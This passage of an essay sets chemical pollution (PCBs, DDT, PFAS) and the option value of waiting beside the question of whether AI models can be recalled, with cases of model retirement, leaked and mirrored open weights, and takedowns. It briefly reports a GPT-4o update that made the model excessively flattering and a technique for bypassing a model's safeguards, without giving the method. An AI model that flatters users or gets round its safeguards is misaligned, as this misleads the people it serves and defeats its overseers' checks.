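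Killer whales are among the animals most at risk from PCBs. Melymuk and colleagues cite a 2018 forecast by Jean-Pierre Desforges and colleagues that PCBs could wipe out more than half of the world's killer whale populations. Desforges and colleagues simulated individual whales over a hundred years, starting from PCB levels measured in whale tissue and assuming that PCBs harm reproduction and weaken the immune system. Nobody can give killer whales measured doses of PCBs, so the size of these effects has to be estimated largely from data on other species. The forecast also depends on how much PCB the whales' prey will contain in future decades. It is better evidence that these populations are in danger than that any particular one will collapse.

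PFOS in American blood fell faster. In national surveys by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the average level dropped by more than 85 percent between 1999–2000 and 2017–2018, after 3M stopped making the chemical. PFOS has a half-life in the body of about three years, so less than 2 percent of the original level would have remained if people had taken in no more. Nearly 15 percent remained, so people must still have been taking some in.

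The phase-out has reduced PFAS far less in the environment than in people's blood. Cousins and colleagues found no evidence of a general fall in environmental concentrations, and they expect levels in rain and inland waters to take decades to approach a few picograms per litre. Blood levels fell because people clear PFOS within years and, since the phase-out, take in less of it from new carpets and food packaging. American blood tests are therefore good evidence that stopping production protects people, but not that the PFOS already released has been recalled.

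### DDT on the seabed and in the ice

Most DDT users sprayed it directly into the environment, so little was left to collect. Some of the largest remaining deposits come from a factory owned by Montrose Chemical, a major American producer. It sent DDT waste through the Los Angeles sewers onto the Palos Verdes Shelf until 1971, and barges dumped more of its waste in deeper water. The EPA has estimated that about 1,700 tons went through the sewers.

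The agency has considered covering part of the shelf with clean sand. This would keep fish and worms away from the DDT but leave it on the seabed. Dredging could remove some of the DDT but might stir up contaminated mud and spread it further.

Nobody has proposed a way to remove the DDT in the glaciers of the Antarctic Peninsula. At the estimated rate, the glaciers would take 900 to 3,600 years to release it all, although faster melting would shorten this.

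### Removing PFAS from water

Chemists can take PFAS out of water, but the most common methods do not destroy them. Activated carbon, a very porous charcoal, and ion-exchange resins, which attract charged molecules, hold PFAS on their surfaces, so somebody then has to deal with the used carbon or resin. *Synergistic Approaches in PFAS Remediation* reports that resins removed about 55 percent of the PFOA and 85 percent of the PFOS from groundwater in one test, while carbon removed about half the PFAS from treated city wastewater. The paper also describes foam fractionation, in which operators blow air through the water and skim off the foam. This works because PFAS cling to bubbles, which is also how they get into sea spray. In a field trial, it removed about half of the total PFAS.

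Other methods break the molecules. In one test, light and a catalyst degraded more than 80 percent of the long-chain PFAS in landfill leachate, the contaminated water that drains from waste, but the treatment took 24 hours. In another, light, a catalyst and ozone together removed only 16 percent in four hours. Many PFAS break down only partway, so the share of fluorine released is a better measure. The best systems in the review released up to 92 percent of it.

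Heat can do better on concentrated waste. Supercritical water oxidation heats waste and air to more than 374 °C at about 220 times atmospheric pressure, and it has destroyed over 99 percent of the PFAS in tests on firefighting foam. The method is practical because a litre of foam concentrate contains a lot of PFAS. Rain on the Tibetan Plateau contains so little that one gram of PFOA is spread through some 18 million tonnes of water. Heating that much water to 374 °C would take about 10 terawatt-hours, more than Estonia's annual electricity use. A plant could recover much of the heat, or filter the water first and burn the filter, but it would still have to collect and pump all the water.

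Cost estimates for PFAS clean-up vary enormously, mainly because they cover different amounts of cleaning:

- Minnesota's pollution agency had engineers design and price treatment for the state's wastewater plants, using existing equipment. In 2023 they put the cost of removing and destroying PFAS at $2.7 million to $18 million per pound, compared with $50 to $1,000 to buy a pound of new PFAS. The state total was $14 billion to $28 billion over twenty years.
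- The Forever Lobbying Project, a group of European journalists working with scientists, published a range for Europe in 2025. Its lower figure of €95 billion over twenty years assumes that emissions stop at once and that clean-up concentrates on long-chained PFAS at the worst sites. The higher figure, €2 trillion, includes continuing emissions and short-chained compounds such as TFA.
- Alison Ling, an American environmental engineer, calculated in 2024 what it would cost to remove PFAS from the environment as fast as industry adds them. She multiplied estimates of emissions by the cost of removing each kilogram and arrived at $20 trillion to $7,000 trillion a year. Annual world output is about $106 trillion.

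Ling's range is too wide to be much use as a budget, and she extrapolates from the cost of existing treatment plants to a scale at which nobody has worked. But even her lowest estimate would take about a fifth of the world's income every year, only to keep the total from rising. The Minnesota figures are more solid, and they show that removing a pound of PFAS costs at least 2,700 times its purchase price. On either estimate, preventing emissions is far cheaper than removing PFAS afterwards.

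Cities will still filter drinking water, with good reason, because filters protect the people who drink it. But utilities treat only the water they sell. The rest of the river carries its PFAS to the sea, and some of that returns in sea spray and rain.

### The Dutch soil limit

The Dutch government initially wrote its rules as if clean soil were still available. Its 2018 limit of 0.1 micrograms of PFOS or PFOA per kilogram of soil halted building projects, and builders could not solve the problem by looking for cleaner sites. Even Swedish forest soils far from any known source had medians of 0.39 micrograms for PFOS and 0.38 for PFOA, according to Cousins and colleagues.

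After builders protested, the government relaxed the limit. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, measured the contamination already present in soil away from known sources. In late 2019 it used those measurements to propose temporary background values of 0.9 micrograms for PFOS and 0.8 for PFOA, eight or nine times the old limit.

The original limit would not have removed any PFAS. Moving soil between fields with the same background level makes neither field worse. A limit is useful for keeping heavily contaminated soil away from cleaner land, and the higher limit can still do that. The mistake was to set the limit before finding out how much PFAS ordinary soil contained.

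Other governments have adapted in similar ways. Authorities in the Stockholm region have advised people not to eat fish from local lakes. Maine banned farmers from spreading sewage sludge on land unless tests show that it contains no PFAS. The ban prevents further contamination but does not remove the PFAS already in the fields.

### Which tasks failed

Clean-up crews can dig out a contaminated site or filter a town's water, but no one has managed to remove PCBs, DDT or PFAS from the wider environment. Concentrations there have fallen only with time, and for many PFAS they have fallen little. These chemicals are beyond recall, meaning that nobody can retrieve or disable everything that has escaped at a cost anyone would bear.

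The failure to destroy PCB stocks is harder to excuse. Governments had incinerators and a treaty with deadlines, and in many cases they knew who owned the transformers containing PCBs. Toronto and Czechia destroyed their stocks in about a decade. Most other countries lacked money, records or enforcement, and some of the PCBs they failed to collect have since leaked and can no longer be recovered.

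Governments had less to collect with DDT. A farmer who had sprayed a field had nothing to hand in, so the only effective time to act was before the spraying. The American ban came only after thirty years of heavy use. It stopped nearly all further use in the country, which is most of what a ban can achieve for a chemical like DDT.

Governments have not yet ended production of PFAS. Companies have stopped making a few of the compounds in some countries, but most remain legal in most of the world. Taking PFAS products out of use will also be harder than it was with PCBs. Melymuk and colleagues call PCBs one of the simpler cases, since most were in large, closed equipment belonging to companies that had to report it. PFAS are in the jackets, carpets and pans of millions of households, and no government has a list of the owners.

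## Irreversibility: what it means and when it justifies waiting

Nobody can gather PCBs, DDT and PFAS back from the wider environment, so people often call this pollution irreversible. A ban can undo only some of its consequences. The less of a new chemical's harm a society could undo later, the stronger its reason to wait before using it.

### Release, contamination, exposure and damage

A company releases a chemical by selling it or letting it escape. The release can lead to contamination (the chemical's presence in air, water and soil), then to exposure (the amount that people and animals take in), and finally to damage, such as disease or the decline of a species.

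A release is reversible as long as someone can still collect the chemical, which is possible for PCBs in a transformer but not for DDT on a field.

Exposure can fall even if contamination does not, as happened with PFOS in Americans' blood after 3M stopped making it.

Damage can also heal while some of the contamination remains. Bald eagles in the contiguous United States recovered from about 400 known nesting pairs in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007, although DDE was still in soil and sediment. Peregrine falcons recovered less completely. They had stopped breeding in the eastern United States by the mid-1960s. Biologists later brought peregrines back to the region by releasing captive-bred falcons from several subspecies, but the original population is gone.

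In other cases the damage remains after the contamination clears. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes in which sewage feeds algae and the trout die out. After a town diverts its sewage, nutrients keep circulating between the algae and the mud, so the water improves slowly. Even when it is nearly as clean as before, the trout may not return, because another fish has taken their place. If the town had acted earlier, the trout might have recovered at least partly. This is called hysteresis, which means that a damaged system does not recover by the same path along which it declined.

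| Chemical | Release | Contamination | Exposure | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | Recoverable from closed equipment | Fades over decades | Down in people, still high in killer whales | Some whale populations may not survive |
| DDT | Unrecoverable once sprayed | Fades over decades | Down since the bans | Most affected bird populations recovered |
| PFOS and PFOA | Recoverable from stored foam, rarely from household goods | Little or no general decline | Down in American blood | Past illness remains |
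| TFA | Mostly unrecoverable, since it forms outdoors | Rising | Rising | Unknown |

"Irreversible" can mean that nobody could undo something or that undoing it would cost too much. Deaths and extinctions are irreversible in the first sense, but the contamination is irreversible only in the second. Existing methods can destroy PCBs and PFAS, so a rich enough civilization could in principle filter the oceans, but nobody would pay for that today. Environmental chemists therefore prefer the term "poorly reversible".

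This kind of irreversibility may not be permanent, because costs can change. A cheaper way to treat water, for instance, might make it affordable to remove some PFAS. Whether something counts as irreversible also depends on how far ahead people look. Fisher and Hanemann treat irreversibility as an extreme case of slow recovery, in which recovery takes forever or at least longer than the period planners consider. By that definition, PCBs in lake mud are irreversible for a government with a ten-year plan, but not for people living two centuries from now.

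### The three conditions for a planetary boundary threat

The scientists who proposed the idea of planetary boundaries in 2009 listed nine of them. Chemical pollution was one, but they could not put a number on it. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, argued that there is no single boundary for chemicals, because different chemicals can threaten the planet in different ways. In their account, pollution poses such a threat if it meets three conditions at the same time:

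- It disrupts a vital Earth system process in a way that nobody yet knows about.
- Nobody discovers the disruption until the effects are global, or are bound to become so.
- The effects are poorly reversible, because nobody can readily reduce the level of pollution.

All three conditions matter, because people can limit the harm if any one of them is absent. If they know about an effect in advance, they can prevent it. If the harm first appears in one valley, they can stop selling the chemical before it reaches the rest of the world. If the pollution clears quickly, a ban soon ends the problem.

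CFCs fit well. They had spread through the whole atmosphere before anyone knew that they destroyed ozone, and they last for decades.

Cousins and colleagues argue that PFAS meet the conditions too. The history of PFAS strongly supports them on late discovery and poor reversibility. Food Packaging Forum's *Research defines PFAS planetary boundary and calculates human health costs* quotes co-author Martin Scheringer as saying that "we can do very little to reduce the PFAS contamination".

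The evidence for a disruptive effect is much weaker. To show one, Cousins and colleagues compared PFAS in rain, surface water and soil with official safety limits. They chose the strictest limits in the world, acknowledged that governments set very different ones, and declined to judge which limits had the best evidence because this was outside their expertise.

The strictest of these limits was also provisional. The EPA issued its advisory levels for PFOA and PFOS while its own science advisers were still reviewing the analysis behind them (Federal Register, 2022). The agency meant the levels to apply only until it had final standards (ASDWA, *EPA Releases Updated Interim PFOA and PFOS Health Advisories*, 2022).

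The chemical industry objected on both counts. The American Chemistry Council's *Setting the Record Straight on Rainwater and PFAS* says that the reported levels are below what EPA-approved methods can detect and that the advisories rest on flawed science. The council represents PFAS producers and, according to C&EN, went to court over the PFOA advisory. Its objection about detection is weak, because research laboratories have measured comparable traces in seawater for more than a decade. Its objection to the advisories is stronger, though the EPA later set even lower health goals for both chemicals, as the legal news site JD Supra reports. But a goal of zero, as for PFOA, doesn't help the test either, because a single molecule exceeds it and the comparison no longer separates serious contamination from trivial.

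The result can depend heavily on the choice of limit, as it does for TFA. Arp and colleagues, who argue that TFA meets all three conditions, report two estimates of the concentration that should be safe for life in water, which differ by a factor of more than 4,000. One research group took 120 micrograms per litre, which had not harmed algae, and divided it by 1,000 to allow for missing data, giving 0.12. The European registration file for TFA gives 560 micrograms per litre for fresh water, also based on algae. Nearly all recent averages for rivers and lakes exceed the lower figure, but only a few places exceed the higher one, such as a French river near a TFA factory, where the concentration reached 7,500 micrograms per litre.

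Arp and colleagues add that TFA may have undiscovered harmful effects. This is possible, as it is for any widespread chemical. The condition about unknown effects helps explain past disasters like CFCs, but it is hard to apply in advance because nobody can identify an effect that is still unknown.

It is also unclear whether harm to human health counts at all. The planetary boundaries concern the stability of the Earth system, and Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* that human health is formally outside the framework. Weaker vaccine responses in children, the basis of the 2022 advisories, are a good reason for a drinking-water limit, but they are far from a disruption of the Earth system. Scheringer, Arp and Cousins (2026), in *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats*, restate the first condition so that it covers human health. This makes the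 case for PFAS easier to prove, partly because the condition itself has changed.

Some researchers have avoided choosing safety limits by setting the boundary at zero for all substances that nobody has fully assessed. Jahnke and colleagues, several of whom worked on earlier versions of the boundary, reject this as unattainable and object that it ignores the benefits of chemicals. They propose tracking production, accumulation and harm separately.

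The evidence shows that PFAS contamination is global and hard to reverse, but not that it has disrupted a vital Earth system process. Even without proof of disruption, a reasonable chance of serious harm can be enough to justify caution, depending on what a government would lose by waiting.

### The value of waiting, worked through

Two papers explain how to weigh that loss. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, planners can still build later if they wait, but cannot get the wilderness or forest back once they build. Option value is the worth of keeping such a choice open until we know more.

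Suppose an authority is deciding whether to allow a new chemical. Using it brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but it has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it does damage of 150 in the second period. The authority will learn at the end of the first period whether the chemical is harmful, and will ban it if so. If nobody can recover what has already escaped, the ban comes too late to prevent the damage.

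| Choice | First period | Second period if harmless (90%) | Second period if harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, with no recall | 10 | 10 | −150 | 10 + 9 − 15 = 4 |
| Wait and learn | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release, with full recall | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The irrecoverable release is worth 4, so it looks worthwhile on its own, but waiting is worth 9. If the authority could recall everything at no cost, it should release at once, for an expected value of 19.

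The last row shows what happens if the authority learns nothing by waiting. At the start of the second period, it would face the same risk with only one period of benefit left. Release would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the authority would never allow the chemical, and waiting would be worth 0. Releasing immediately would be better, because it is worth 4.

Fisher and Hanemann measure option value as the value of the coming information if the authority waits, minus its value if the authority releases. If the authority waits, the information is worth 9, the difference between the second and fourth rows. After an irrecoverable release it is worth nothing, because the damage will happen anyway, so the option value is 9. An authority that ignored what it would learn would compare 4 with 0 and release, which is the mistake that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified. This result does not depend on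 risk aversion, since the table uses plain averages.

Irreversibility alone does not justify waiting. By waiting, the authority gives up a benefit of 10 and avoids an expected harm of 15. If the chance of harm were 5 percent, the expected harm would be 7.5. Release would then be worth 12 and waiting 9.5, even though the release would be just as irreversible.

Recall that cost nothing would make release better than waiting if it prevented just over a third of the damage. If recall prevented all the damage, release would be the better choice as long as recall cost less than 100, because the authority would pay for it only if the chemical turned out to be harmful, which has a one in ten chance. If recall cost 120, the authority would still want to pay once harm appeared, to prevent damage of 150, but waiting would have been the better choice at the outset.

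### What the argument takes for granted

The authority in the example learns about the harm whether or not it allows the chemical. Fisher and Hanemann state this assumption explicitly, and suggest that the information might come from a separate research programme. Feeding studies could have revealed some harms early, such as the toxicity of PCBs and the thinning of eggshells. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone, about a decade before other scientists measured the hole over Antarctica. But waiting provides this kind of information only if somebody does the research. If governments had delayed PFAS for thirty years and paid for no studies, they would have known little more at the end.

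Some harms may only appear when people use a chemical outdoors. A small trial may then be better than either full release or waiting. Suppose the authority allows a tenth of the normal use in the first period, and this is enough to reveal any harm but would cause only a tenth of the damage. The trial brings benefits of 1 in the first period and 9 in the second, with an expected harm of 1.5, so it is worth 8.5. But the trial must be large enough to reveal the problem, and some effects take decades to show. According to Scheringer and colleagues, PFOA had been on the market for 75 years before it was officially identified as a human carcinogen in 2024, so a society that waited for that finding would have gone without PFOA for those 75 years.

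The example also assumes that a ban ends the use, but companies design products and factories around a chemical and become reluctant to give it up. Scheringer and colleagues call this lock-in. Chrome platers, for instance, used PFOS to suppress toxic mist, although they could have kept the bath under reduced pressure instead. Lock-in strengthens the case for waiting, since a later ban may be slow or incomplete. The case is weaker if the authority controls only some producers. If a factory abroad releases the chemical anyway, a country that waits gives up the benefit and may still suffer the harm.

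Economists also disagree about how far the result applies when the choice is how much to release, rather than whether to release. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning can lead people to commit more at the start. A firm that cannot easily replace machines with workers may buy extra machines before it knows what its product will sell for, because without them it could not expand if the price turned out high. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that what matters is whether learning moves people towards the more flexible choice, which is not always the smaller one. They conclude that the argument holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one exception, when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.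 This is also a reason to be careful with the example, which treats benefits of 10 now and 10 later as interchangeable.

### Sunstein's objection

The Rio Declaration of 1992 calls for precaution against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects that refusing a technology can cause irreversible damage too. If a government delays a drug that works, some patients die before it arrives. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argued that DDT bans meant to protect birds and people could deprive poor countries of one of their best tools against malaria.

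Sunstein agrees that flexibility is worth giving something up for, but objects to counting only the irreversible losses from acting. The worked example can account for this objection by including the lives the chemical would save in the first period in that period's benefit. If that benefit were more than 15 rather than 10, immediate release would be better than waiting, even with no recall.

### DDT and malaria

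To control malaria, workers spray DDT on the inside walls of houses. Many malaria mosquitoes rest on a wall after biting someone, and the DDT kills them or drives them out. One spraying can work for six months or longer, which keeps the cost down.

Malaria fell dramatically at first. Sri Lanka had nearly three million cases in 1946, when it began spraying widely, and 17 in 1963. India went from an estimated 75 million cases a year around 1950 to about 100,000 in the mid-1960s. Better treatment helped, but DDT clearly saved a very large number of lives, though probably tens of millions at most. In 1970 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that DDT had prevented 500 million deaths in little more than two decades. That can't be right, because it would mean about 25 million a year, and malaria had been killing a few million people a year before DDT.

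Sunstein's objection is therefore a strong argument against refusing DDT entirely in 1945. Many people would have died during a twenty-year wait to learn that DDT thins eggshells, and those deaths would have been irreversible.

The argument is weaker against the bans that governments actually adopted. Sri Lanka stopped most of its spraying in 1964, eight years before the American order of 1972, because malaria had almost disappeared. By 1969 it again had more than half a million cases a year. In India, where spraying with DDT remained legal throughout, cases rose to more than six million in 1976 as funding weakened and mosquitoes became resistant. The American order did not cover health uses or exports, and the United States had eliminated malaria about twenty years earlier. Much of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst, had never had a large DDT programme.

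The bans probably did some harm indirectly. Aid agencies became reluctant to pay for DDT, and fewer companies sold it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths this caused.

Using DDT too freely also causes an irreversible loss in malaria control, because mosquitoes become resistant to it. A few mosquitoes carry genes that help them survive the insecticide, and each spraying leaves more of their offspring alive. Scientists had found resistant malaria mosquitoes in Greece by 1951. Farming made the problem worse in places like Central America, where spray from cotton fields reached the water where mosquitoes bred. Resistance can decline after spraying stops, but it tends to return quickly when spraying resumes. Heavy use on farms thus made DDT less effective against malaria, in addition to damaging wildlife.

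Governments could probably have treated farming and malaria control differently from the start, because malaria control needs much less DDT. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends at most 2 grams of DDT per square metre of wall. A house with 200 square metres of sprayed surface, treated twice a year, needs at most 0.8 kilograms a year. The 36,000 tonnes that Americans used in 1959, mostly on crops, would have been enough to treat 45 million such houses for a year. An early ban on farm use would have prevented most of the contamination and left plenty of DDT for malaria control, though farmers would have lost some of their crops. Spraying houses still has a drawback, because the people who live in them take in more DDT than almost anyone else.

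The Stockholm Convention eventually drew this distinction. During the negotiations, the World Wildlife Fund asked for a worldwide end to DDT by 2007, and more than 400 malaria specialists and other scientists signed a letter opposing a deadline. Governments agreed to an exemption instead. A country that wants to use DDT must register, follow WHO guidelines and report on its use every three years. It is supposed to use DDT only if it has no safe, effective and affordable alternative.

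The exemption proved useful in South Africa. Malaria cases fell steeply after KwaZulu-Natal returned to DDT in 2000, although DDT was not the only cause, because the province also introduced a better drug in 2001. The authorities could return to DDT only because the rules still allowed it and a factory still produced it.

DDT is now a minor tool against malaria, which still kills about 600,000 people a year. Health workers rely mainly on bed nets treated with other insecticides. India has long been by far the largest user of DDT. When the treaty's members review the exemption in 2027, option value will also count in DDT's favor. If the last registered factory closes, a country whose mosquitoes become resistant to every other insecticide may have to wait for somebody to build a new one.

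## Can an AI model be recalled?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours, because every copy in use is on machines that the developer or its business partners run. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once many people have downloaded it. The same is usually true of leaked weights, unless the developer acts before anyone has shared them widely.

Returning a copy of a model achieves little, because the person who returns it can keep another. Recalling a model therefore means deleting its copies or stopping people from running them.

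### Switching off a hosted model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly retires older models to free computers for new ones. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice and the name of a replacement. After the retirement date, programs that request the old model get an error message. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026 and retired it on 5 August. Amazon and Google also offer Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates, so shutting off even a hosted model can require action by more than one company.

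In an emergency a developer can act much faster. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company announced the same day that it had to disable both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, 2026).

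The government was apparently worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If Anthropic is right, the order took two models out of use but left most of the capability that worried the government available in other models.

### What remained of GPT-4o

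OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o more slowly, and user demand for the model outlasted its first removal. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model excessively flattering, then rolled it back within days. That August it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but restored it for paying customers after they protested. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second removal, noting that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day.

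OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but kept it in the API, which outside developers use to connect their own programs to a model. OpenAI set 23 October as the end date for the earliest API version, and a post on its community forum lists another GPT-4o shutdown for 14 January 2027.

| Date | Change to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
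| 13 May 2024 | Launch |
| August 2025 | Removal from ChatGPT, then return for paying customers |
| 13 February 2026 | Second removal from ChatGPT; API access continues |
| 23 October 2026 | End date for the earliest API version |
| 14 January 2027 | Further API shutdown, according to the forum |

Some users depended on GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that 0.1 percent of users came to about 100,000 people a day, assuming 100 million daily users. A psychologist quoted in the article says that for the most attached users, losing the model is like losing a close friend. Eight months after its withdrawal, people were still campaigning for its return, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. On 7 October one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's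 weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. This would free OpenAI from having to run the model, but the company could not withdraw it afterwards.

The weights of a retired model usually survive as well. Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring the models back. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers can still use the model and developers can request access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

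Retiring a model therefore takes it out of use without deleting its weights, just as a ban on PCBs left behind electrical transformers full of the chemicals. This is reasonable for a model that is merely outdated. But a regulator who wanted a dangerous model gone would also have to get the stored weights deleted, or at least make sure nobody could steal them.

Models trained on a hosted model's answers can survive too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some GPT-4o users were using the API to train their own versions at home. The usual method is to collect many of a model's answers and train an open-weight model to produce similar ones. The result can pick up the original's tone and some of its abilities, but it is a different model. OpenAI can't switch it off because it runs on somebody else's computer.

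OpenAI can switch off versions of its models that customers have trained further on OpenAI's servers. Under its rules, these versions stop working on the same date as the original model. A developer can therefore easily withdraw a derivative of its model if it hosts both.

### How copies of open weights multiply

Most developers who publish weights put them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Some people who download a model upload it again, there or on another website. This creates a mirror, a second public source that stays up if the developer deletes the first.

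File-sharing networks make copies even harder to remove. BitTorrent splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file can also send pieces to others. The file stays available as long as the participants together have every piece, so nobody can end the sharing by shutting down one server. NTIA, a US government agency that studied open weights, cites the French company Mistral, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B this way. The agency concludes that developers cannot withdraw access to weights they have published.

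A website can recognize an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short code that software calculates from the file. But changing a single weight gives the file a different hash, and people often change weights. They train a model further on their own material, or merge it with another model by combining the two sets of weights. They also compress it, typically by storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16, for example, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The smaller file behaves much like the original, but a search for the original's hash would miss it.

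Another common kind of derivative is an adapter, a small file of changes to a base model. People can share an adapter on its own, but it does not work without the base model. If someone could delete every copy of a popular base model, thousands of adapters would stop working too.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced many of them back to a parent model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that more than 200,000 models on the site generated text as of July 2025. In September 2025, Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, said that other people had made more than 170,000 derivatives of them.

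These figures are a rough guide to how many copies exist. Many of the listed models are experiments that hardly anyone uses, and download counts include repeat downloads by the same computer. But none of the figures include copies on private machines. The family trees are also incomplete, because they rely largely on what uploaders say about where a model came from.

Licenses do not track the copies either. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives often carry looser licenses than the models they were built from, sometimes in breach of the original license. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used one of Meta's models although its license forbade military use.

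Recalling a file from many people is difficult even if nearly all of them cooperate. Suppose 1,000 people have a copy, and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting it when asked. On average ten copies would remain, and the chance that none did would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. One remaining copy is enough for somebody to upload the model again. It is optimistic to assume, as this calculation does, that the holders act independently and are equally willing to delete the file, because the people who most want to use a forbidden model are the least likely to delete it.

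### Leaked weights: LLaMA and Miqu

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

Meta sent takedown requests to websites that carried the weights or helped people get them. One of its notices to GitHub, a site for sharing code, was about a short program that downloaded the weights. GitHub could remove the program, but Meta had no equivalent company to contact about the BitTorrent network.

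The requests did not stop people from using LLaMA. In March a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published software that could run the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop, and hobbyists were soon adapting the models. In July Meta released Llama 2 to the public with a license that allowed most commercial uses, so most people had little reason to look for the leaked version. It is therefore difficult to know how long people would otherwise have kept using it.

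Mistral hardly tried to recall a leaked model. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit Mistral, rather than demanding that the model be removed. The leaked copy contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer recognize its model or work out who leaked it, but does not disable the model.

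Stolen weights could be easier or harder to recall than these. A thief who wants to sell the weights or keep an advantage has a reason not to publish them, so there may be only a few copies, and police who find the thief early might seize them all. But the developer may not know about the theft, and a foreign government that has the weights is unlikely to give them up. Even after a successful raid, nobody could be sure the police had found every copy.

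### Published models that were taken down

On 15 April 2024 a team at Microsoft published two WizardLM-2 language models. It deleted them about a day later, explaining that it had forgotten to run the test for toxic output that Microsoft required. By then people had downloaded the weights, and they soon uploaded them again, as the license permitted. The technology news site 404 Media reported that the models were spreading widely, and companies that run open models for paying customers went on offering the larger one. The team promised to release the models again after the test but never did.

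The team had also announced a third version, with 70 billion weights, for release a few days later. It never came out. Microsoft could withhold this version because nobody outside the company had received it, but failed to withdraw the two it had published for a day.

In October 2022 the American company Runway released the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text. Stability AI, which had paid for much of the computing, asked Hugging Face to take them down, then dropped the request the same day. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection of images used to train such models included child sexual abuse material. He recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. Runway removed the model almost two years after releasing it.

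Runway deleted its Hugging Face page in August 2024 without giving a public reason. Programs that fetched Stable Diffusion 1.5 from that page stopped working. Within days, their owners could switch to a mirror on the same website, whose page describes it as a copy of the deleted one. The mirror has remained popular, so the removal seems to have disrupted use of the model only briefly. It also didn't disable the many adapters that people had made for the model.

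In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processors. Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt at the University of Oxford had just counted almost 35,000 models for making deepfakes (fake images of real people), most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96 percent of the models depicted women. Many were adapters, which a person could make from 20 photographs in about 15 minutes.

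In July 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. If that number is comparable with the Oxford count, only about a seventh had reappeared there within two months, although others may have reappeared elsewhere. The ban probably made it harder for casual users to find a model of a particular person. It could do less to stop determined users, who might already have a copy or could make a new one in 15 minutes.

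None of these cases was a controlled test, nobody measured total use before and after a withdrawal, and private use can't be observed. But across these cases, copies returned within days or weeks when enough people wanted them. Removing a model from a popular website can still reduce casual use, which is worthwhile if casual users do much of the harm.

Use of a model can also fade without a recall, as people move to better ones. Özcan and colleagues found that five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But an old model that few people run is still available to anyone who wants it for tasks that newer models refuse.

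### Large models need large computers

NTIA notes that takedown requests may work better on large models, because people are more likely to run them in commercial data centers. A court or government can order a data center's owner to stop running a particular model. People would still have the weights on their disks, but many would have no other computer powerful enough to run them.

The method has limits. The owner of a data center cannot always tell which model a customer is running, particularly if the customer has altered or renamed it. Some users own suitable machines, and others could rent them in a country that does not enforce the order. Compression and cheaper chips also let the same model run on smaller computers over time. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

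### Chinese models in American products

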